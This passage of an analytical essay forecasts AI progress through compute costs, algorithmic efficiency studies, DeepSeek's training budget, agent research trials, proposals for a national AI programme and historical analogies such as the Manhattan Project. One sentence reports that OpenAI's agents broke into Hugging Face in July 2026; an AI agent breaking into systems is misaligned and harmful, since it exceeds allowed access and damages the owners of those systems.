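These figures include the chips used to answer customers' questions, which made up about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026.

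Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever helped found in 2024, raised $1 billion that year with about ten employees. It fits the claim about few people but not the one about few resources.

### Testing an idea at scale

A small group can still have the next important idea. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network that processes text one step at a time. It was a standard tool for language until the Transformer replaced it. It is less clear whether a small group can show that its idea beats the methods large companies already use.

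In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together, they made training at this small scale only 7.9 times more efficient, even including the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

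They found a much larger effect when they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. For each kind of model, error falls as compute *C* rises, roughly according to a power law:

Older method: error = a × C^(−α)

Newer method: error = b × C^(−β)

Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which the newer method reduces the compute needed:

Gain = k × C^(1 − α/β)

Here *k* is a constant that depends on *a*, *b* and *β*. If *α* and *β* are equal, the newer method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If *β* is larger, as it was for the Transformer, that proportion grows with the size of the training run. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute developers were using in 2023 gives a 352-fold saving, even for an early version of the Transformer.

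Gundlach and colleagues estimate that new algorithms brought a total gain of about 3,360 times at 2023 scale. They attribute 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to just two changes: the move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. A developer using a million times less compute would have seen a total gain of only about 20 times from the new algorithms, less than it would have got from faster chips.

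A small group trying to improve language models could unknowingly discard a good idea, because a method that would save a large company most of its costs might look no better than the existing method on a small model, or even worse. The Transformer is a partial exception, because its inventors could see its advantage on eight chips.

The largest figures are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while a large commercial model has hundreds of billions. A small error in measuring *α* or *β* would change the results considerably. They also admit that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers.

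Their results support Byrnes in one respect, since they suggest that a few design changes matter much more than a long series of small refinements. In a note he added in July 2026, Byrnes argued that much of the steady algorithmic progress in language models comes from their dependence on data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like AI would not share. If he is right, we can learn little from experience with Transformers about how much compute his kind of AI would need.

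Companies spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares each company's total spending on research compute with the cost of the final training runs that produced its released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
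| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released. The shares are estimates with wide margins of error, because Denain and Wu had to guess how efficiently each company used its chips and what it paid for them.

A follower might avoid much of this cost by learning from the leaders' papers and models. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right. Even if a group can save money this way, it is copying the leaders' work rather than advancing the frontier.

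### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. Many commentators nonetheless took it as proof that a small company could now match the American giants for almost no money.

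If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at the three companies above, all the computing behind it would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because those shares cover every model that a company released in a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. DeepSeek's owner, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. About 200 people are named as contributors to V3.

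V3 was still more efficient than GPT-4. Training it took about a sixth of the operations estimated for GPT-4, and it did better on most tests. But GPT-4 was 21 months older, and the study behind the figure of 22,000 found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.

Expected saving after 21 months = 2^(21/8) = 6.2 times

By this measure, DeepSeek was roughly on trend. It did somewhat better than the trend, since V3 outperformed the original GPT-4, but the cost had been falling for everyone.

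DeepSeek shows that about two hundred good engineers with a rich owner can come close to the frontier for far less than the leaders spend. It is a small industrial laboratory, and a group like the one that built AlexNet could not have afforded even its chips.

People with very little money can at least use what the large companies have built. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a gaming chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A person at home can therefore run a model that would recently have been among the best in the world, although a large organisation usually had to train it.

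### Agents as research staff

AI agents could make small teams viable again by doing work that once needed hundreds of employees. In July 2026 one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used about fifty agent workflows to port Bun, the widely used programming tool he had created. Porting means rewriting software for a different language or system, and a program this large would normally take a team of engineers a long time. But Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner had the backing of a large AI company.

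A port is also unusually suitable work for agents because anyone can check the new program by testing whether it does the same things as the old one. Research on a new question has no old program to compare with. Agents have beaten human experts at some AI research tasks that are also easy to check, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible, where a computer can score each attempt.

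*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no preset measure of success. The questions were the central ones in two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the results.

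The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only on a software fault and other practical matters. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

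The research was much worse. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but abandoned them after small, inconclusive tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their model budget.

Neither agent made good use of criticism. The experiment's AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether this reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

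Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result could soon be out of date.

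Better agents would not necessarily help small groups catch up, because agents need compute too. At the budget in this experiment, one agent working all year would cost about $180,000, not counting the chips it ran its tests on. A small group could afford several agents, but a company that spends billions on research computing could run tens of thousands.

Suppose research output is the square root of the number of workers multiplied by the number of chips. A team with ten people and 1,000 chips is competing with a company that has 1,000 people and a million chips.

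| Who does the research | Company's output compared with the team's |
|---|---|
| People only | 316 times |
| Agents, in proportion to each side's chips | 1,000 times |
| So many agents that both sides have all the workers they can use | 32 times |

The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why agents could help either side. At first they would favour the company, which can run more of them. If extra workers eventually stopped being useful, the company would keep only its advantage in chips for experiments, and the gap would be smaller than before agents existed.

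Chips might matter much less to a group looking for the kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects. The group's main problem would be deciding which unpromising idea deserved another month of work, and the agents in this experiment were particularly bad at that. Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only as ordinary research tools do.

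## What a national AI programme would add

If access to chips largely determines who reaches the AI frontier, a government could try to get there first by putting most of its country's chips under one organisation. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a proposal of this kind its top recommendation. It asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.

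Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar a few months earlier. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects an American government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He predicts that the leading companies will merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site, and Congress will vote trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thinks the companies will probably work for the defence department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be nationalised outright.

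His reasons concern control more than speed. He thinks that no private company can keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. A single project could also pause for safety checks without an American competitor overtaking it. These arguments might justify a national programme even if it did not speed up development.

Aschenbrenner cites March 2020 as evidence that governments can act suddenly. Congress took only weeks to appropriate more than 10 per cent of GDP in response to COVID-19. But much of that money went straight to households and businesses, and a government can send out payments much faster than it can build power stations.

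### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how much faster a national programme could be. They imagined the American government spending $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 per cent of GDP, the share NASA received at its peak. They assumed that 80 per cent of the money buys hardware, and that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year.

Hardware, at 2025 value = 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) = $779 billion

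Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second. Less precise arithmetic doubles that speed, but a training run achieves only about 40 per cent of a chip's theoretical maximum. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would therefore use

Training compute = 779 × 10^9 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales and estimated that the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. They say these could perform 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. With the settings of the first calculation, the total is about 1.9 × 10^29, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10^29.

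A run of that size would be about 500 times as large as the largest up to mid-2025. If training compute grows fourfold each year, companies would reach that size without a national programme in 4.5 years (log 500 / log 4), at the end of 2029. The programme would indeed be two years ahead.

More money isn't the main reason for the gain. The 27 million chips are roughly what Berg and Ho expected American buyers to own anyway, so most of the acceleration comes from concentrating them. They estimate that pooling the companies' computing power would make the largest training run four to five times bigger, even if the share of chips devoted to that run stayed the same. If compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, a gain of 4.5 times saves

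Time saved = log 4.5 / log g

This is 13 months if *g* is 4 and 11 months if *g* is 5, so their figure of about a year is right. More recent estimates give a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 five American developers together had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, of which OpenAI, the largest, had 1.74 million. Pooling their chips would have produced 3.5 times OpenAI's computing power, an increase that takes about 11 months when computing power grows fourfold a year.

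The gain happens only once. After the merger, the programme would grow at the old rate and stay about a year ahead of where its largest member would have been. Pooling would save more time if growth slowed. If compute only doubled each year, a 4.5-fold gain would save 26 months.

The other year has to come mainly from giving a single training run a much larger share of the chips. Somebody would have to take those chips from customers or from the experiments researchers use to decide what to train.

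### The electricity it would need

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. Their figure is probably much too low, because a server with eight H100s draws up to 10,200 watts, before the 10 per cent they add for cooling and other overheads.

Power for 27 million H100s = 27 million × (10,200 / 8) × 1.1 = 37.9 GW

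Newer chips do more work per watt, which reduces this to about 18.5 GW. Berg and Ho then multiply by 0.4 to allow for utilisation. But that figure normally describes how much of a chip's theoretical speed a training run achieves, and a chip still uses a lot of power while waiting for data. If the chips draw between 70 and 100 per cent of their rated power, the run needs 13 to 18.5 GW.

Berg and Ho point out that new gas-fired plants planned for 2027 would provide 8.8 GW, which is enough if the programme needs 7.4 GW but less than half of what it would require at 18.5 GW. They also suggest enlarging one of two planned sites by drawing power from the surrounding state.

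| Site | Already planned | Share of the state's capacity needed to reach 7.4 GW | Share needed to reach 18.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 3.4 GW | 3% | 10% |
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | 4.5 GW | 6% | 29% |

Berg and Ho considered a single site because it is the hardest case, but engineers could split the run between several. At Berg and Ho's prices, 18.5 GW of gas plant would cost roughly $20 billion, a small part of the programme's budget. Construction time would be a bigger obstacle than cost, because a plant of more than 3 GW has usually taken about five years to build.

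### Private spending in 2026

When Berg and Ho wrote, it looked as if only a government would spend $244 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta now plan about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is almost three times the annual spending of the programme Berg and Ho imagined. It is 2.4 per cent of the American GDP figure behind their estimate, about $30.5 trillion. Because the economy has grown since, the true share is probably nearer 2.3 per cent, still more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

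Not all of this spending is for AI in the United States. Amazon also builds warehouses, all four companies build data centres abroad, and some of the new servers will run ordinary websites and business software. But the amount for AI in the United States would fall to $244 billion only if two thirds of the total went to other things, and the total excludes every other company that buys AI chips.

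If the American government wanted faster AI progress, matching Apollo's budget would therefore add little. But the companies' spending won't by itself produce Berg and Ho's enormous training run, because it is split between competitors and much of it will go towards serving customers.

### What the American government has done

The Genesis Mission is the official programme most often compared with the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes its aim as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, which is different from trying to build the most capable AI model.

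Genesis is a research portfolio. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) puts its first-year total at 297 projects. Twelve larger awards in October came to $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. One team is simulating a fusion device, another is expanding a database of RNA structures, and a third is designing microchips for environments such as space.

In the Genesis Mission's first year, about fifteen federal agencies committed more than $5 billion and companies promised $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft bill would provide about $468 million for Genesis work, less than 1 per cent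 of the department's total of $54.2 billion reported in Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that its funding was too small for the impact it ought to have. He has also disputed reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it.

| Spending | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
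| Four companies' capital spending in 2026 | $725 billion | Planned |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure for the Pentagon | $46 billion | Requested, bill apparently stalled |
| Federal agencies' commitments to Genesis | over $5 billion | Committed |
| Companies' contributions to Genesis | $2.5 billion | Committed |
| Senate draft for Genesis in 2027 | $0.47 billion | Not yet law |

The Pentagon's $46 billion request is the closest the government has come to paying for AI computing on a large scale. It was part of a $350 billion defence package described in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Early in December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the package appeared to have reached a dead end. Senate appropriators have proposed moving some of the administration's defence request into the ordinary budget,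 so part of the money might survive. Even the full amount would be about 6 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend.

Temporary funding for the government ran until 11 December. A week earlier, negotiators were discussing an extension of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. An extension normally holds programmes at the previous year's funding level, but the White House asked for exceptions. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists some of them, including $2 billion for Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, and several weapons, but does not list Genesis.

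On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it has 120 days to advise the president on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches. When it started work in October, it told the laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

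Members of the force met the companies that had signed the White House accord on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board review of their compliance by the end of January. The published results concern supervision and include nothing about merging the companies or building data centres for the state.

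Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system hacking critical systems by itself, to help persuade Washington to start a national project. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The government responded with a voluntary accord and a task force, which counts somewhat against his forecast. But his deadline hasn't passed, and he expected a slow start like that of the uranium committee of 1939, which gave Fermi only $6,000.

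### China's lithography programme

China's government has chosen a narrower goal, better suited to a crash programme. The most advanced AI chips require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine for making chips with extreme ultraviolet light. It nearly filled a factory floor and could generate the light, but it had not made a working chip. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes, and some recruits worked under false names. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

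The Chinese programme has a specified goal, one sponsor and a deadline, and its engineers know the goal is possible because ASML has already reached it. Nobody can write an equally precise specification for artificial general intelligence. The programme is also trying to catch up, so it is little evidence that a state can advance the frontier. ASML took about eighteen years to get from a prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China's engineers can save much of that time by learning from a finished machine, but they still have to make theirs precise and reliable enough for a factory.

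If they succeed, China could make far more of its own AI chips, and American export controls would matter less. A state can therefore affect who reaches the AI frontier without training a model itself.

### What only a state could supply

A national programme could use the Defense Production Act to obtain turbines, transformers and electricity for a data centre. The act lets the American government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and take over resources. Companies can already pay for chips, but they can't order a power plant's owner to serve them first, as the government can. The government used the act more than a hundred times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar power.

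The government can also shorten the wait for permits, though it doesn't need a national programme to do so. On 1 December Congress passed a bill that generally limits environmental impact statements to two years and gives agencies another 90 days for the remaining approvals. The bill should help private data centres as much as public ones. But a project that applied in December 2026 and needed the full two years would get approval a year after Berg and Ho's target date.

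Security is a stronger reason for state involvement. An intelligence agency knows more about foreign spies than a company does, and it can vet and watch staff in ways a private employer can't. But the Army's precautions at Los Alamos did not stop Fuchs. A merged programme would also let a single spy learn what five companies now keep from one another.

A national programme could also pool the resources of the largest AI companies. Competition law and commercial rivalry make it hard for them to merge, and only a government could compel them to or exempt them from the law. A merger would let them share knowledge as well as chips. They probably repeat many of one another's failed experiments, because they seldom publish their failures. Berg and Ho don't count the benefit of sharing knowledge, and nobody outside the companies can say how large it is.

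### What could cancel the gain

More chips can't speed up some of the work. Developers usually test a method at several smaller scales before they risk a very large run, and each test has to finish before they can learn from it. A 500-fold increase is 2.7 tenfold steps. If each step took a year of trials, training and repairs, the programme would have needed 2.7 years, slightly more than the two and a half that Berg and Ho allowed. They acknowledge this problem and suggest it may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and work than expected.

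Skipping steps can save time, as it did for the Saturn V, or end in failure, as it did for the N-1.

A merger would also remove competitors who might try something different. Five separately managed companies can try several approaches at once without anyone planning it. One programme could still run several research groups, as Groves did, but a single director who favoured one kind of model could commit them all to the same mistake, as the Fifth Generation's planners did. Losing this variety would matter more if the remaining work required a new idea than if it mainly required more chips.

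Berg and Ho raise another difficulty. A government is most likely to start such a programme during a crisis, but if that crisis were a war over Taiwan, it could cut off the supply of chips, since Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's best ones. Congress might then fund the programme when there were few chips to buy.

Rivals might also attack the programme. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect others to sabotage it. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and eventually bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues call the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They expect it to discourage countries from racing to build superintelligence, and regard a national Manhattan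 Project for AI as a provocation.

Even a modest chance of sabotage could outweigh the benefit of pooling. If pooling saves one year and a successful attack would delay the programme by *D* years, the expected gain disappears when pooling raises the chance of a successful attack by 1/*D*. That is 50 percentage points for a two-year delay, and 20 points if the attack destroyed a very large power plant that took five years to replace. Spreading the chips over many sites would reduce the damage from any one attack, but spies could still steal the model from the least secure site.

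Sabotage may be a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A government can usually tell when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it may not know when a rival's AI project is about to succeed, or whether a cyberattack has set the project back by a week or a year. It might attack too early and start a war over an ordinary data centre, or wait too long because the project looked like any other company's. A merged national programme on one huge site would be easier to recognise than today's competing companies, and so easier to deter or attack.

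## From historical cases to AI forecasts

Supporters of a national AI programme often appeal to history. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The argument behind such comparisons is that past programmes were fast because of how governments organised them, so an AI programme organised the same way would be fast too. This argument needs four premises.

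1. The past programmes we know about fairly represent all the attempts.
2. The organisational feature in question made the successful ones faster.
3. AI shares the conditions that allowed the feature to work.
4. The gain would be large compared with the rate at which AI is already improving.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). If any premise is false, the conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the historical argument would not support it.

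### Few cases, and not a fair sample

Suppose governments start twenty crash programmes, five succeed, and historians write about all five successes but only five of the fifteen failures. A reader of these histories would conclude that half of crash programmes succeed, when only a quarter do.

Even without this bias, the sample is tiny. If only 30 per cent of crash programmes succeeded, there would still be a 9 per cent chance that both the Manhattan Project and Apollo did. The two also came from the same rich country within a generation, so they are not really independent.

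Many lessons for AI rest on a single case. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the efforts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they have only one case and that the historical record may be biased. Reading the archives more carefully can reduce the problem of bias, but not the problem of having only one case.

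The second premise is hard to establish even from a fair sample, because money, authority and good information tended to occur together. Ord adds that chance plays a large part in developing a technology, so the same project might turn out differently a second time.

Sometimes the cause may have been a person rather than the organisation. The American businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic between 1857 and 1866, and kept raising money after the public had lost confidence. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace suggests that his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years. She relies mainly on Wikipedia for this, so historians would need to check it. If she is right, a forecaster who studied only how Field's companies were organised would have missed this cause.

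The evidence from industrial laboratories is stronger on this premise, particularly for the advantage of working close to users. But AI companies already test their research in products with millions of users, so a national programme would not add this advantage and might remove it.

### How AI differs from the earlier programmes

The third premise faces five main difficulties, and they do not all affect a forecast in the same way.

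Unlike the Manhattan Project and Apollo, AI has no agreed end point. Groves needed a bomb that exploded, and Kennedy wanted astronauts to land on the Moon and return safely. Christiano's forecast concerns world economic output, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI by its ability at mental tasks. A system might meet one standard years before the other. A government could still run a crash programme towards a narrower goal, such as a training run of a given size, but reaching that goal might not produce the capability it wanted.

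**AI has many uses.** An unfinished Moon rocket is useless, but a company can sell each version of a model while it works on the next. Christiano argues that early sales attract rivals, so a long secret effort is less likely. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to releasing a general, improvable capability to the public. The contrast is strongest for models that companies release, since a laboratory that kept its best model for internal research would look more like Los Alamos.

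**People can copy software.** Some researchers want governments to control AI chips much as they control uranium. Hatz notes that those who have developed this idea in detail admit that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model. Because software is easy to copy, leads in AI should be shorter than the lead in the atomic bomb was, unless the leader's security is very good.

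**Private investors pay for most AI development.** In October 2026 two newspaper columnists made this their main objection to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) quotes his own Financial Times column, which attributes the difference to "political economy". The column describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy. AI companies first paid for their research from their own large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as the race grew more expensive. Tooze also reports a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

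In *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a Wall Street Journal column reprinted in Mint, Peggy Noonan rightly points out that the American government began and oversaw the work on the bomb, whereas private companies began and paid for AI. The wartime scientists were also trying to end a war, and she sees no comparable emergency behind today's AI race. She goes too far when she says that all of AI's inventors and leaders admit it may bring physical disaster, since Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has long dismissed such fears.

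Noonan is mainly asking who should be in charge, and Tooze thinks the comparison makes the present look more reassuring than it is. Neither is trying to forecast how fast AI will develop. Private finance could speed up AI development or slow it down. Investors who lose confidence can stop funding it, whereas Groves did not depend on investors. But if a large part of the economy comes to depend on AI spending, governments will be reluctant to slow it down.

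The comparison with the Manhattan Project has also become very loose. The original project employed 125,000 people at its peak. In 2015 Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk that would recruit about fifty talented people, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *US media criticise OpenAI chief executive Altman* (2026).

**AI may help to improve itself.** An atomic bomb did nothing to design the next one. If AI systems could do a share *f* of research work in almost no time, and people still did the rest at their old pace, the work would go faster by at most

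Speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

The speed-up is limited to a factor of 2 when *f* is 50 per cent, 10 when it is 90 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent, so the last few per cent matter a great deal. The remainder includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so a shortage of chips could keep the speed-up small even if the agents were excellent researchers. For the bomb and the Moon rocket *f* was close to zero, so those programmes are no guide to how high it could go in AI.

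### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Hatz argues that critics make too much of differences like these. She searched academic databases and the web and selected 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Some cover the early years of the bomb, and others cover military strategy, international institutions or domestic safety rules.

She replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases aren't closely similar. It can supply concepts, as nuclear deterrence did for Hendrycks and his colleagues' idea of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It can also warn against a bad policy. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American advantage. A plan that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably meet the same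 objection. Finally, nuclear history can make radical proposals more respectable, because serious people once considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work.

People can also learn from a historical comparison by seeing where it fails. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* recounts that Demis Hassabis has held up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as an example for AI. Many of the works in Hatz's review examine that idea and conclude that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.

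Hatz is right about these uses, but none of them is a forecast. A planner can borrow the concept of deterrence without assuming that AI resembles plutonium, but using the Manhattan Project's 34 months to forecast AI requires assuming that the remaining work is similar in kind and amount. She also left out works that make no recommendation for AI, so we can't tell from the 43 she selected how often researchers examined the nuclear case and found nothing they could use.

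### Sudden jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts assembled a larger set of cases for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers looked for technologies that seemed to have advanced suddenly and collected past performance data on each. They measured a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years it actually took. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, a new machine that takes it to 800 has delivered 100 years of progress in five years, which counts as a 95-year jump.

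They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them of at least a hundred. Many of these came from data too patchy to show the normal trend. They judged that only ten events produced a jump of at least a century that was clearly outside the earlier trend.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Egyptian king |
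| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | Private company |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Private company |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Private company |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | German military |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Two airmen, for a newspaper's prize |
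| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | Public authority |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | American government |
| Intercontinental missile, 1950s | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 | Soviet government |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | University researchers |

The jumps in the table came from different kinds of organisation, and only the bomb and the missile came from anything like a crash programme. The table can't show which kind is most likely to produce a jump, because it leaves out the companies, armies and universities that tried and failed.

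A jump on one measure may also be worth little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. Grace calculates that a ship would have been quicker than the first Atlantic cable for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts found a large, clear jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. Its researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they call the result a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. They also warn that the data probably contain many small errors and that their test for a clear jump relies on judgement. Because they disclose the direction of their selection bias, readers can allow for it, which they can't do with most collections of famous inventions.

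Turning the results into a forecast is still awkward. The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, while 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, clear jumps. Suppose AI sets a new record every month. The first figure implies a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump each year, and the second implies

1 − 0.986¹² = 16 per cent

The study's two answers differ by a factor of about 160. Some trends cover thousands of years but have few records, so jumps look rare when counted per year, whereas AI developers publish new results constantly.

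The study found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet arrived. This is weaker evidence for gradual progress in AI than it sounds, because a smaller jump can still change a field, as AlexNet's did. The winning error rate in AlexNet's contest fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, a drop of 2.4 points. The next year AlexNet cut it by 10.5 points, to 15.3 per cent. At the earlier rate that would have taken 4.4 years, so AlexNet's jump was 3.4 years. Ten years is a high threshold in a field where training compute grows fourfold a year, because over that time compute grows about a millionfold.

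### The same gain against a faster trend

The speed of AI's existing trend is also the main problem for the fourth premise. By Grace's figures, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT by weight to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years. The plutonium bomb of 1945, counting the weight of the whole weapon, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. This was 2,250 times better than the best earlier explosive. If explosives had kept quadrupling every thousand years, the same gain would have taken

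1,000 × log 2,250 / log 4 = about 5,600 years

AI Impacts' figure of about 7,000 years is of the same order. If a government somehow multiplied the largest AI training run by 2,250, with training compute already quadrupling every year, the programme would be ahead of the trend by

log 2,250 / log 4 = about 5.6 years

The same multiple saves a thousand times fewer years in AI because AI is moving a thousand times faster. Even this smaller gain would require several times the increase that Berg and Ho thought a national programme could achieve. They expected their increase to put the programme about two years ahead. Crash programmes look most impressive in fields where little was happening before, and a lot is already happening in AI.

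However, training compute is only an input, and a new method could improve performance without more of it. Grace attributes the atomic bomb partly to massive investment and partly to a newly discovered physical phenomenon. AI already has the investment, so if it lacks a discovery comparable to fission, a programme that mainly bought chips would not supply the more important factor.

### Will a second developer catch up within a year?

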